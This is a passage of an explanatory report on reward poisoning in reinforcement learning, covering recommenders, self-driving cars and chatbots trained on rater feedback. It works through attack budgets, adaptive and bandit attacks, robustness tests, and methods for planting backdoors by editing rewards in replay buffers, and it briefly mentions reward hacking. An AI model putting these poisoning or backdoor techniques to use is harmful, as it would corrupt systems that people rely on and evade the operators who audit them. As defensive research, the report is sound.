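# Poisoned and malicious feedback in reinforcement learning, from self-driving cars to recommendation systems

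## How learning from rewards works and who can tamper with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers use it, or have proposed it, for recommending videos and products, driving cars, timing traffic lights and training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The system learns which actions are good only from the rewards, so anyone who can falsify them can change what it learns. Researchers call deliberate falsification of this kind reward poisoning.

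### States, actions and long-run value

A learner is always in some state, such as a car's position and the colour of the light ahead. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as braking or turning. The reward then scores the result. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical scheme for driving, in which the reward is positive when the car gets closer to its destination and negative when it collides with something.

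*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a running example small enough to work out by hand. Five squares lie in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. From any other square the learner can step left or right, but a step left from the leftmost square hits a wall and leaves it in place. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives +1. The best policy is to keep going right.

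How much better right is than left depends on how heavily the future counts. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the learner tries to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. For values closer to 1, Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with γ = 1 − 1/T looks roughly T steps ahead. A controller that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 therefore plans about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead.

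The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. This example uses γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, a reward of exactly 1 for the last step into the goal. Stepping right from square 3 earns −0.1 and leads to a square worth 1, so its Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. The other entries use the same calculation. The last column shows the value gap, which is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the alternative.

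| Square | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (next to the goal) | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.458 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| 1 (next to the wall) | 0.458 | 0.312 | 0.146 |

A learner does not start with this table. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fills it in from experience. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and landing in state *s′*, it moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

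$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learner usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning about the others.

The attacker in the toy problem wants the learner to bump into the wall whenever it is in square 1, and only has to replace *r* with *r* + δ before the update. Suppose δ is 0.15 for each bump and zero for everything else. The attacker chooses 0.15 because it is just above the value gap in square 1. The reward for a bump is now 0.05 instead of −0.1, so bumping forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, more than the 0.458 for walking to the goal. The algorithm still works as designed, but it settles on hitting the wall. Moving right is still best in the other squares, so a tester who starts the learner in any of them will find nothing wrong.

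Many practical problems are simpler than this because an action affects only the next reward. Researchers call these one-step problems bandits, after the slot machine. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the state is the page someone is reading, the action is the advertisement the system shows, and the reward is a click. The advertisement doesn't affect which page the next visitor opens. In a full Markov decision process, the action also affects the next state, as turning a car's steering wheel does.

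This difference matters to an attacker. In the simplest bandit, a false click distorts only the estimate for one advertisement on one kind of page. In a decision process, the "max" term in the update can carry the distortion backwards: when a false reward changes the best value in one state, it also changes the value of every action that leads there. In the corridor, rewarding bumps in square 1 raises the value of stepping left from square 2 from 0.312 to 0.35, although the attacker changed no reward in square 2. The distortion goes no further because stepping right from square 2 is still worth 0.620 and remains the best move. A false reward large enough to make left the better move in square 2 would affect square 3 as well. The designer of a recommendation system may treat it as a bandit, where each suggestion is a separate choice, or as a decision process, where suggestions gradually change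 the user's tastes.

### When the learning happens

False rewards can change a policy only while the system is still learning from rewards. An online learner updates its policy as it operates, so an attacker has to alter each reward as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. Anyone whose behaviour produces rewards for such a system can feed it false ones for as long as it runs.

Offline learning separates data collection from training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard definition, in which the algorithm gets a fixed dataset of transitions (state, action, next state, reward) and has to learn the best policy it can from that data, with no further interaction.

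*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reserves the term "offline" for learning from existing data without gathering more, because the older term "off-policy" also covers methods that reuse old data while still gathering new data. According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), offline learning is most attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare, robotics and driving. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to run red lights on public roads to learn to avoid doing so.

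Zhang and colleagues regard the stored data used in offline learning as the easier target, because an attacker can see all of it at once and choose which records to change. The attacker needs write access to the dataset or a role in producing it. Offline learning therefore shifts the risk from tampering on the road to tampering by whoever collected, stored or supplied the records.

Once training is over and the policy is frozen, a false reward can no longer change it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical aim of offline learning as producing such a policy, to be deployed as a final decision rule. In practice, policies are often frozen only until the next update. Engineers can tune an offline policy online, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, and Demontis and colleagues note that carmakers may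 periodically update the policies in vehicles already on the road. If the new training data comes from those vehicles, attackers again have a way to influence the policy through false rewards.

A newer exception is agents that learn "in context". Their parameters stay fixed, but they take recent rewards as part of their input and adjust their behaviour to them, so freezing the parameters does not protect them from attackers who corrupt those rewards after training has ended. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies such attacks.

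### Where rewards come from, and who can alter them

Recommendation systems and chatbots mostly infer their rewards from what users do. Zhang and colleagues list clicks, purchases and time spent on an item as signals for recommendation systems, and the length of the conversation or the sentiment of the replies for conversational systems. Anyone with an ordinary account can falsify these signals without breaking into the system, and someone who wants more influence can run more accounts. The usual motive is to promote a product, channel or candidate, or to make a rival less visible.

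Their example is a chatbot that greets people with a compliment and treats a grateful reply as a positive reward. If a hostile user answers angrily, the greeting scores badly. They also cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. Tay is good evidence that ordinary users will mis-teach a public system for fun, but it is weaker evidence about rewards, because those users supplied text rather than rewards.

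Raters are the people, paid or unpaid, whose judgements of a system's outputs are used to train it. Developers commonly fit a reward model to those judgements and use it to score outputs that no person has looked at, so one dishonest rating can influence many later rewards. A hostile rater can get access by taking a job with a labelling contractor, or just by using the feedback button. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of users who supply malicious rewards so that the system learns to perform badly, without trying to teach it any particular behaviour.

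In driving and traffic control, rewards usually come from sensor measurements, such as a car's progress towards its destination or the length of a queue at a junction. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, name corrupted vehicle sensors as a threat alongside fake users and malicious human feedback. To tamper with a sensor, an attacker must be physically near it or have access to the link that carries its readings. The attacker may want to cause a crash, or just to shorten their wait at the lights.

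Much of the training happens in simulators, where code calculates the reward. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an untrusted simulator as a practical example of their attack and mention that it could be used to plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives correctly until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. This attacker is a supplier, an insider or someone who has compromised one of them. Few people have that access, but those who do control every reward the learner receives.

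The same difference in access matters when reading the theory. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' analysis sits between the environment and the learner, sees the learner's current Q-values, and can adjust any reward. Xu and colleagues' attacker knows far less, with no knowledge of the learning algorithm or how the environment behaves, but still sees each state, action and reward during training and can change the reward at any step. An insider at a simulator company fits the theoretical attacker well, but a person with two hundred fake accounts can only add false feedback to a stream of honest feedback and cannot change anyone else's clicks.

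The stakes also differ. Driving is safety-critical because one wrong action in one state can kill someone, and no amount of good driving afterwards undoes it. A car that behaves properly in 99.9% of situations is not safe if an attacker chose the remaining 0.1%. This risk is mostly hypothetical so far, because Demontis and colleagues found that the published attacks on driving systems came largely from simulators and that researchers had not tested most of them on actual cars.

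A single bad recommendation, by contrast, wastes a few seconds of someone's time. Recommendation systems become critical because they reach so many people. If a poisoned policy changes what one user in a hundred sees first on a service with 100 million users, it affects a million people, and hardly any of them can tell. No individual suffers an injury that an investigator could trace, but the combined effect may be enough to move a market or, as many feared in Romania's 2024 presidential election, sway a vote.

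### What counts as poisoning

Many rewards are wrong even though no one tampered with them, because people click by accident and sensors are noisy. Maity and Mitra model an untampered reward as its true average plus a random error that averages zero. These random errors cancel out as data accumulates, so the error in the learned Q-values shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T samples, and four times the data halves it. Poisoned rewards bias the Q-values in a direction the attacker chose, and collecting more data does not remove that bias if the same proportion of rewards is poisoned.

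*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the effects of random noise and an optimised attack on a simulated two-legged walker that learns from stored data. The walker scored 3,718 on clean data. Across three settings of the attack budget, it scored between 3,084 and 3,325 with random noise and between 681 and 924 under the optimised attack. Good performance on noisy data is therefore very weak evidence that a system would cope with an adversary.

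Honest bias is harder to classify. Raters who sincerely prefer long answers will push a chatbot towards length, and collecting more ratings from the same people will not correct this. Their ratings affect the learning algorithm in the same way as poisoned ones. Unlike attackers, biased raters do not change tactics when engineers install a filter. But they may well be the majority, in which case their ratings do not look unusual and a method that looks for outliers will miss them.

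In reward hacking, the reward is genuine, but the learner earns it in a way its designers did not want, because they specified it badly. Murphy uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a system that is rewarded for making paper clips and converts the whole world into a paper-clip factory. A more everyday example would be a recommender that maximises clicks and so comes to favour misleading thumbnails. Even perfect detection of fake accounts would not fix this, because every click is genuine.

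A test-time attack deceives a trained system without changing what it has learned. Some of the attacks that Demontis and colleagues review use patterns painted on the street to make a car leave its lane. The car drives correctly once the paint is removed because its policy never changed, whereas a car with a poisoned policy can go wrong on a clean road. Backdoor attacks involve both training and test time, since the attacker corrupts the training first and shows the trigger later. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker alters (environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy), but one falsified speed sensor reading in a car that is still learning may fit two of these categories by corrupting both the observation and the reward.

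### How much an attacker may change

An attacker who could rewrite every reward without limit could teach a learner almost anything, so theorems about poisoning assume a limit on the attacker, called the attack budget. Researchers measure this budget in three ways.

- **Largest change per reward.** Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every reward, but none of them by more than Δ, so that |δ_t| ≤ Δ at every step *t*.
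- **Total change.** Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the sizes of all the changes over the whole of training, C = Σ|δ_t|.
- **Share of corrupted data.** Maity and Mitra let each reward be false with probability ε, where ε is below one half, and put no limit on how false it is.

Some attacks are described using more than one of these measures. Xu and colleagues count the corrupted steps and also cap the change at each. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates all three measures for its own attack: over T steps, the total change is at most Δ × ε × T, where Δ is the cap on each change and ε is the fraction of steps corrupted. With a million rewards, a cap of 0.5 and 2% of steps corrupted, the total change is at most 10,000.

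The best way to measure tampering depends on the attacker. A click is either 0 or 1, so a fake user can never change a reward by more than 1, and the useful measure is the share of clicks that are fake. Someone who tampers with a sensor may be able to change every reading but has to keep each change small enough to escape notice, so the natural measure is the size of the largest change. If every false reward takes the attacker money or effort, the total change best reflects that expense.

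The same attack can also look small by one measure and large by others. In the corridor, the attacker who adds 0.15 to each bump never changes a reward by more than 0.15, but after a thousand bumps the changes add up to 150. Once the learner is in square 1, it spends nearly all its time bumping the wall, so nearly all the rewards it receives there are false. A proof that a learner can withstand wildly false rewards in 1% of cases would give it no protection from this attacker, who makes a small change to almost every reward.

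## How false rewards change what a system learns

In the corridor, an attacker made hitting the wall slightly more rewarding than walking to the goal, and the learner hit the wall indefinitely. Suppose the learner already has the correct table of values. In square 1, it values stepping right at 0.458 and stepping left, into the wall, at 0.312. In one of its occasional random moves, it steps left, stays where it is and receives the true reward of −0.1. The update compares the old estimate, 0.312, with −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458, which is also 0.312, so the estimate doesn't change.

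Now the attacker adds 0.2 to that reward. With the learning rate α at 0.9, the value that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, the update becomes

$$Q(1,\text{left}) \leftarrow 0.1 \times 0.312 + 0.9 \times (-0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.458) = 0.492$$

This is more than 0.458, so a single false reward has reversed the learner's preference in square 1. In general, changing a reward by δ moves the estimate by αδ, which is 0.18 here. A learner with α = 0.1 would have moved only to 0.332, and the attacker would have needed many such changes, or a single change of about 1.5.

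The effect also wears off. If the next bump earns the true reward of −0.1, the estimate falls back to 0.358 and right is the best move again. An attack's long-term success therefore depends on how far the attacker can push the values by repeatedly changing rewards.

### How large the changes must be

Zhang and colleagues answer this for an attacker who may alter every reward, but none by more than Δ. If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, each value rises by Δ for the next step, γΔ for the step after that, and so on, which sums to Δ/(1 − γ). No attacker under the same cap can do better in the long run, in either direction. Writing Q* for the correct values, the learner's estimates eventually satisfy

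$$\left|\,Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\,\right| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof compares the poisoned learner with two imaginary learners that go through the same states and actions, one always receiving a reward that is Δ too high and the other a reward that is Δ too low. The poisoned learner's estimates stay between theirs at every update, and the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning gives the values at which the imaginary learners' estimates settle. The result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and gradually shrinks α.

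With γ = 0.9, then, an attacker can move any value by up to ten times the cap. To reverse a preference, the best they could hope for is to lower the best action by the full amount and raise another by the full amount. A value gap wider than 2Δ/(1 − γ) is out of reach, which gives a safe threshold:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{(smallest value gap in any state)}$$

If the cap is below Δ1, the learner learns the best policy in every state, whatever the attacker does. A second threshold, Δ2, uses the same formula with the largest gap the attacker must overturn to impose a particular target policy. If the cap is below Δ2, the attacker cannot impose the whole target policy but may still make the learner choose badly in some states.

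At the other end is a cap above which an attack is sure to work:

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times \text{(largest gap the attacker has to overturn)}$$

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues construct the attack. The attacker first chooses the table of values they want the learner to learn. In each targeted state, they raise the target action's value by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower all the others by the same amount, which reverses any gap smaller than 2Δ/(1 + γ). They then calculate the rewards that would produce that table. Changing a value by some amount requires an equal change in the reward, plus up to γ times that amount to offset the changed values of the next state. The total is at most Δ, so the attack stays within the cap.

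If γ = 0.9 and the gap is 1 in every state, then Δ1 = 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 and Δ3 = 1.9 × 1/2 = 0.95. An attacker who can change each reward by up to 0.04 is sure to fail, and one who can change each by up to 1 is sure to succeed. If the cap is 0.5, these theorems don't establish whether the attack can succeed. This undecided range widens as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. Δ3 is 19 times Δ1 here, but 199 times Δ1 when γ = 0.99.

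Zhang and colleagues calculate a Δ1 of 0.0069 and a Δ3 of 0.132 for their own version of the corridor, where the last step also carries a penalty of 0.1. An attacker can succeed below Δ3, for example by adding 0.11 to the reward for every bump and subtracting 0.11 from the reward for every step to the right. Bumping forever is then worth 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, while walking to the goal from square 1 is worth less than 0.01. In simulations with a cap of only 0.1, every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried still worked, although their simulated learner kept α fixed instead of shrinking it.

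Δ1 is hard to use as a safety margin because it depends on the smallest value gap between actions in any state, which nobody knows before the system has learned. In a system with millions of states, two actions will almost certainly be nearly tied somewhere, so Δ1 will be close to zero. A learner loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly tied actions, so a near-zero Δ1 is less alarming than it sounds. For a car, Δ2 for a target policy that includes a dangerous action would be more informative.

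Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart in value. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen every gap tenfold, but this helps only if the cap on how much an attacker can change a reward does not grow too. If designers make a click count for 10 instead of 1, a fake user who could turn a 0 into a 1 can now turn it into a 10.

### Attacks that watch the learner

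The attack behind Δ3 is non-adaptive, meaning the false reward depends only on what the learner just did and where it ended up. For the learner, this is the same as being in a different environment with fixed rewards. The attacker then has to wait until the learner has tried the relevant actions often enough through its own exploration.

In the corridor this wait can be very long. The target policy is to bump the wall in square 1 and go right everywhere else, and the learner starts each episode next to the goal. Once it has learned to go right, it reaches square 1 only through a run of random steps to the left. If it explores on 10% of its steps and half of those go left, it takes on average one step left for every 19 to the right. Each added square therefore multiplies the expected wait by roughly 19.

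An adaptive attacker also looks at the learner's current Q-table, and can use temporary rewards to lead the learner where they want it. Zhang and colleagues call their version the Fast Adaptive Attack. In the corridor, the attacker first makes leftward steps look good, so that the learner walks to square 1. There they make bumping look good, then restore the preference for going right in the other squares. At each step, the attacker calculates the exact change to the reward that will give the desired action the highest value after the update. The attack begins with the target states farthest from the learner's starting point. If the attacker taught the learner to go right in square 2 before dealing with square 1, they could no longer lead it to square 1 without undoing that lesson.

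The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states in which the attacker wants to change the policy. If that number is small, the time grows only polynomially with the total number of states.

In 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps each, the non-adaptive attack with a cap of 0.2 needed 9,430 steps on average to impose the target policy. With a cap of 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack needed 30.4 steps, and a version tuned by a separate learning algorithm needed 13. The higher cap gave the adaptive attacks an advantage, but Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks under an equal cap of 2 in corridors with 3 to 12 squares. The time needed grew exponentially with corridor length for the best non-adaptive attack, but only linearly for the adaptive ones. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage, because changes that small cannot steer the learner quickly.

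All this assumes the attacker knows the environment, the learning algorithm and the current Q-table, and lacks only the outcomes of future random events. Someone who has broken into a training cluster might know that much. An outsider is usually limited to a non-adaptive attack, and if that takes months, the operator has that long to notice it.

### Why attacks on bandits are cheap

An attack that imposes a policy quickly can still require a large total change to the rewards. The attacker in the corridor rewards the action they want, so they have to change the reward for every bump for as long as the learner keeps bumping. They could instead leave the reward for bumping unchanged and subtract 1.5 from the reward whenever the learner steps right out of square 1. Bumping forever is worth −1, but stepping right is now worth 0.458 − 1.5 = −1.042, so the learner still chooses the wall. Each change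 is ten times as large as before, but the attacker makes one only when the learner steps right, which a learner that explores less and less will hardly ever do.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves theorems based on this idea for two standard bandit learners. One is ε-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time. The other is UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the average of each action it has rarely tried and picks the highest total. The attacker does not change the reward for the target action. When the learner tries another action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average below the target's, with a margin for random error.

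Once the target looks best, the learner makes only about log T other choices over T rounds, so the total change the attacker has to make also grows in proportion to log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that total. If the attacker raised the target's reward instead, the total would grow in proportion to T, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target in almost every round.

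In one simulation, the target action's average reward was 0.1 lower than the alternative's. Without an attack, an ε-greedy learner chose the target 6 times in 10,000 rounds. Under attack, it chose the target 9,994 times. The attacker altered rewards only when the learner chose the other action, so it altered at most six. In a simulation of ten million rounds, a UCB learner under attack chose the target in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

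Jun and colleagues set no limit on the size of these few changes, which can be very large. They point out that applications with bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis, such as those that use clicks, which an attacker can't make count for less than 0. Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner, sees each choice and its reward, and knows the algorithm and how noisy the rewards are. It does not need to know how good any action really is.

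*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removes the need for the attacker to know the learner's algorithm. Its attack works against any bandit learner with low regret, where regret is the reward a learner loses over its whole run compared with always choosing the best action. The attacker makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to time, while the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically. The same trait that makes these learners good makes them easy to attack, because they quickly stop trying actions that look bad, so the attacker seldom has to make them look bad again. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total change needed to attack UCB to the order of the square root of log T, where T is the number of rounds, and proved the first lower bound on the change such an attack requires.

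An attacker that sees the learner's choice before acting has a large advantage. Liu and Shroff contrast their result with work on learners that resist corruption, in which the attacker must fix its changes for all actions before the learner picks one. In that setting, a learner that chooses partly at random can make the attacker waste much of its budget on actions the learner does not take. The defences discussed later in the report rely on limits of this kind.

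Liu and Shroff also study a learner that collects data all day and updates overnight, so the attacker can edit the whole day's records at once. For learners that rely on averages, finding the smallest edit is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. Suppose the stored data has 900 records of action A with an average reward of 0.6 and 100 records of the target action with an average of 0.5. The attacker wants to lift the target's average above A's while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. The best edit raises each of the target's 100 rewards by a little over 0.09 and lowers each of A's 900 rewards by 0.01. Most of the change goes to the target's rewards because the target has few records. In the online attack, the learner would be choosing the target all the time, so the attacker would have many more of its rewards to raise.

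### Why some environments resist

In ordinary bandits, an attacker who can change rewards without limit after seeing the learner's choice can promote any action with little tampering. This is not true of every decision process. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for which linear decision processes an attacker can poison with little tampering.

In a linear decision process, a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the probabilities of the next states depend on them in a similar way. The learner estimates the weights instead of a separate value for each state and action, so what it learns about one action also changes its estimates for others with similar features. This can make an attack harder.

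Suppose a single state offers actions A, B and C, and C's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. The estimated reward for C is then always the average of the other two. An attacker can't make the learner prefer C, because an average can't be larger than both of the numbers it comes from. False rewards that lower the estimate for A or B also lower the estimate for C. Promoting A is much easier, since the attacker only has to lower B's estimate below A's, which puts C's below A's too.

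The test searches for false reward weights that make the target policy look best by the widest possible margin, ε, subject to three constraints.

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the false rewards must exceed that of every other action by at least ε.
- In those states, the false reward for the target action must equal the true one. The attacker then pays nothing while the learner does what they want.
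- The false weights must stay within a fixed size, so that the false rewards are no more extreme than the model allows for true ones.

This is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best margin efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. If the best margin is positive, the attacker can feed the false rewards to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The learner then departs from the target policy in a shrinking share of episodes, and the attacker needs to alter rewards only in those. If the best margin is zero or negative, there are learners without defences that no attacker can steer to the target policy with so little tampering. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear decision processes.

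They call such cases intrinsically robust, meaning only that the effort needed for a successful attack grows at least in proportion to the length of training. An attacker with enough resources or patience may still be willing to make that effort. Robustness also depends on the target policy. In the example with three actions, the same state is robust when the target is C but vulnerable when it is A.

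To run the test exactly, an attacker needs to know the features, the true reward weights and how the environment moves from state to state. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who starts without this knowledge, estimates what they need during roughly the first √T of T episodes, and then attacks. Under several further assumptions about the learner and the data, the total amount of tampering grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4. If this version of the test finds no attack, a different attack might still work.

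The researchers tested the theory on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill (Mountain-Car), making a two-legged robot run (Half-Cheetah), and swinging a pole upright and balancing it (Pendulum). The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards and the pole to stay at 90 degrees. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that made each one approximately linear. They collected 100 of the resulting environments that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total change levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target policy.

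| Task | Judged vulnerable: change levelled off | Judged vulnerable: target policy adopted | Judged robust: change did not level off | Judged robust: target policy not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicts well, but most of its errors are the worse kind, in which a vulnerable environment is classified as robust. In 7 to 12% of the environments classified as robust, the learner adopted the attacker's policy anyway. That error rate might be tolerable for a recommendation system but not for a self-driving car.

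A more basic limitation is that the features come out differently each time the network trains, so the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in the next. The test's result therefore applies to the learned linear representation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say there may be no guarantee for the original environment. An engineer can't use the test to certify that driving, or even Half-Cheetah, is robust. It may still help in choosing between representations, if the engineer can say in advance which target policies an attacker would want.

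### Deep learners and a small share of false rewards

Systems that drive cars or control robots usually rely on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table or the weighted sum. Theorems about exact thresholds don't apply to these networks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues ran experiments with an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works, and who wants only to make the learner do badly.

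The obvious attack, adding a fixed amount to rewards at random moments, often has no effect. If all episodes have the same length, it shifts every policy's expected score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Xu and colleagues instead generate a random policy before training starts and use it in one of two ways.

In the action-evasion attack, the attacker picks a policy at random and penalises the learner whenever its action matches, or nearly matches, the one that policy would take. The learner therefore learns to avoid one arbitrary action in every state. In a maze with a single way out, the forbidden direction will probably be the right one at some junction, which would keep the learner from getting out. In an open space, the learner can avoid the forbidden directions and may still do quite well. The action-inducing attack covers that case by penalising every action except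 the random policy's, so the learner ends up copying a policy that wanders aimlessly.

Like the bandit attacks, both attacks need little tampering because the learner soon begins to avoid the actions the attacker penalises. When Xu and colleagues tracked the learner on one task, Mountain-Car, it rarely took those actions after the first few rounds of training.

The experiments ran the attacks on eight simulated tasks and six deep learning algorithms, corrupting between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps and keeping the total change within an episode below the difference between the best and worst possible scores. Each result is the average, over ten runs, of the score of the best policy the learner found at any point, a measure that favours the learner. Random changes usually left performance close to normal. The two targeted attacks usually reduced it substantially, but neither was always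 the more damaging. Action evasion did more damage to one algorithm on Half-Cheetah, and action inducing did more to another on Mountain-Car. Both failed in a few cases, such as against one algorithm learning to land a simulated spacecraft.

Defences should be tested against strong attacks, because a system that survives a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one that requires no more of the attacker. Xu and colleagues found that a published robust algorithm had been tested only against an attack that flips rewards, which was not very effective in their own tests.

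### How a backdoor is learned from rewards

If an attack makes a policy perform badly everywhere, the operator will usually notice and not deploy the system. A backdoor is harder to notice because it confines the bad behaviour to situations the attacker chooses. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to plant a backdoor by changing only the rewards.

The researchers begin by training a normal policy. The target policy copies it in ordinary states and takes a fixed bad action in states that contain the trigger. For CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of centre, and the bad action is to push further right. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the trigger is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. For the two-legged Walker2D, it is a backward lean of more than 34 degrees.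 The bad action makes both robots fall over. They chose triggers that a normally trained policy rarely encounters.

During training, the attacker edits the rewards in the replay buffer, the store of recent experience from which the learner trains. The attacker uses two neural networks, one to estimate the Q-values they want the learner to have and the other to calculate how much to change each reward. In each round, the change to a reward is the value the attacker wants for the action minus the sum of the honest reward and the discounted value of the next state. The attacker also adjusts the desired values to keep the total squared change small, while holding the target action's value above every alternative's by a set margin. A larger margin teaches the backdoor more firmly but distorts more of the data.

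The table compares the average scores of a clean policy and a poisoned one. For each task, it uses a margin at which the attack did serious damage but stayed fairly well hidden.

| Task (margin) | No trigger: clean | No trigger: poisoned | Trigger: clean | Trigger: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (4.0) | 471 | 468 | 464 | 136 |
| Hopper (0.5) | 3,486 | 3,410 | 3,449 | 610 |
| Walker2D (0.25) | 3,541 | 3,378 | 3,350 | 962 |

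The trigger itself does no harm, since the clean policies score nearly the same with and without it. A tester who never sets it off would see the poisoned Hopper lose about 2% of its score and could easily mistake this for ordinary variation between training runs. But the margins in the table are favourable to the attacker. At other settings, Hopper lost up to 23% of its normal score and Walker2D up to 26%, which an operator would probably notice. With the smallest margin, the CartPole trigger lowered the score by only 5%. An attacker who can't try several margins first would therefore risk making the attack too obvious or too weak.

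In a separate comparison on CartPole, simpler attacks planted the backdoor just as well. One penalised wrong actions by a fixed amount, one used the largest and smallest possible rewards, and one used random amounts. All the poisoned policies scored between 7 and 16 with the trigger and between 490 and 497 without it. The newer method was better concealed because its changes in the triggered states measured only 1.64, compared with 4.00 to 9.99 for the others. It spreads smaller changes over many ordinary states and relies on the Q-learning update to carry the effect to the triggered ones. An inspector who looks only at the rewards in suspicious states would therefore find less evidence of the attack.

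Fixed-size changes may work less well on harder tasks. *SleeperNets* (2024) analyzes backdoor attacks that always set the reward to the same positive or negative number, and concludes that they often fail either to plant the backdoor or to keep it hidden. This is partly because value gaps differ from state to state, so a change too small to overturn one preference can be far larger than needed to overturn another. The *SleeperNets* attack sets the false rewards after an episode ends, using everything that happened in it.

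Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the learning algorithm or the environment, but who can write to the training data and later show the system a trigger. They acknowledge that such access is not always realistic, and that making a robot fall over is easier than making it carry out a different task. Their work builds on Li, Zhang and Wu (2024). That earlier paper, *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, tested a similar method in a maze, where the attacker could also falsify the record of which state came next but needed to know which next states were possible.

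Backdoors also work outside simulators. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a successful attack with printed triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The physical setting made the attack harder, because an attacker can alter what the camera sees but not the robot's other readings. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a robot that had to balance a ball while driving towards a table. When it saw the trigger, it almost always turned left. An attacker could plant this backdoor without changing any rewards, so even a complete audit of the reward records would miss it.

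Audits that look only at training can miss some backdoors. According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, earlier research on backdoors in deep reinforcement learning assumed an attacker with full access to the training pipeline. The paper presents two attacks that need less access. One plants the backdoor after training has finished, and the other hides it in a software component, where it survives even if the operator retrains the whole system.

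## How fake users mislead recommendation systems

Unlike many of the attackers described so far, someone who runs fake accounts can only add their own clicks, views and dislikes to everyone else's. Whether that is enough to mislead the system depends on how the service turns users' behaviour into reward.

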